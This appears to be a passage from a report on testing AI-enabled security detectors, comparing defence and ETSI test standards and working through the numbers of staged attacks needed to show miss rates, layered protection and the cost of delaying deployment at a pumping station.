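US defence manuals set out what is required and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development, and another of the department's guidebooks (2025) covers autonomous systems. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that the department issued a further manual under its new name in March 2026.

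| Source | Attacks covered | New tests after changes | Pass mark for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapusta and colleagues | Any that threaten the claims | Required after major changes | Left to each project |
| Bastian's plan for SABER | Physical, AI, cyber and electronic, in combination | Four experiments per exercise | None, only targets for the red team |
| ETSI's standard | Attacks on AI in general | Recommended after major updates | None |
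| Department of Defense manual | Poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction | Required when set criteria are met | None |

None of the four gives a measured attack success rate for a system in use. AV-Comparatives' certification for air-gapped sites has a pass mark, but the test consists of only five attacks and one legitimate update.

### Use as an aid, and the cost of waiting

An operator needs much less evidence if the detector is not the only protection. Suppose the fence and a steel door stop 90% of break-ins by themselves. To keep the overall success rate below 1%, the cameras and caretakers have to stop more than 90% of the remaining intruders. To show a miss rate below 10%, the operator needs 29 attempts without a miss, about a tenth of the 299 needed to show a rate below 1%.

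The fence and door need their own 29 attempts, because their 90% figure also has to be tested. The camera tests should then use intruders who know how to beat the fence and door, since the same people may also be better at hiding. Combining two results at 95% confidence guarantees only 90% confidence in the overall figure, but 58 attempts are much easier to run than 299.

A list of permitted programs can add a similar simple layer to the control computer. The malware detector then checks new software before the operator adds it to the list, so a miss matters only if someone also approves the malicious program.

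This reasoning holds only if the detector adds alarms without reducing other protection. If the caretakers stop patrolling because the cameras seem reliable, the cameras become the main defence without the evidence to justify that role.

Waiting for full assurance also has drawbacks. Suppose patrols alone miss 30% of intruders, and adding cameras reduces this to 10%. With two attempts a year, delaying the cameras by a year for testing would allow an average of 0.4 more successful break-ins. Kapusta and colleagues make the same point about military projects, where uncertainty over testing and approval has slowed the adoption of potentially useful AI.

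The case for early use weakens if people come to depend on the cameras. Suppose the patrols stop, and an attacker who knows how to beat the cameras then succeeds 60% of the time, while other attackers still succeed 10% of the time. If q is the share of attackers who know how, installing the cameras early reduces break-ins only if

0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q < 0.3

which means that q has to be below 40%. Only an adaptive red team can show how hard the cameras are to beat, and therefore whether q is likely to be that low.

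Testers can gather evidence sooner without lowering the standard of proof. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon's safety rules for tests should account for the different risk that uncrewed systems pose to human life, which would make testing more efficient. It also warns that a system with good technical measurements may not perform well in operation, so the time saved would be best spent on realistic tests.

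The pumping station's operator could also switch the cameras on during the test year while the caretakers keep patrolling. Every visitor the patrol meets but the cameras miss would count towards the baseline miss rate. The operator would still need staged attacks to find out how the cameras perform against someone trying to deceive them.
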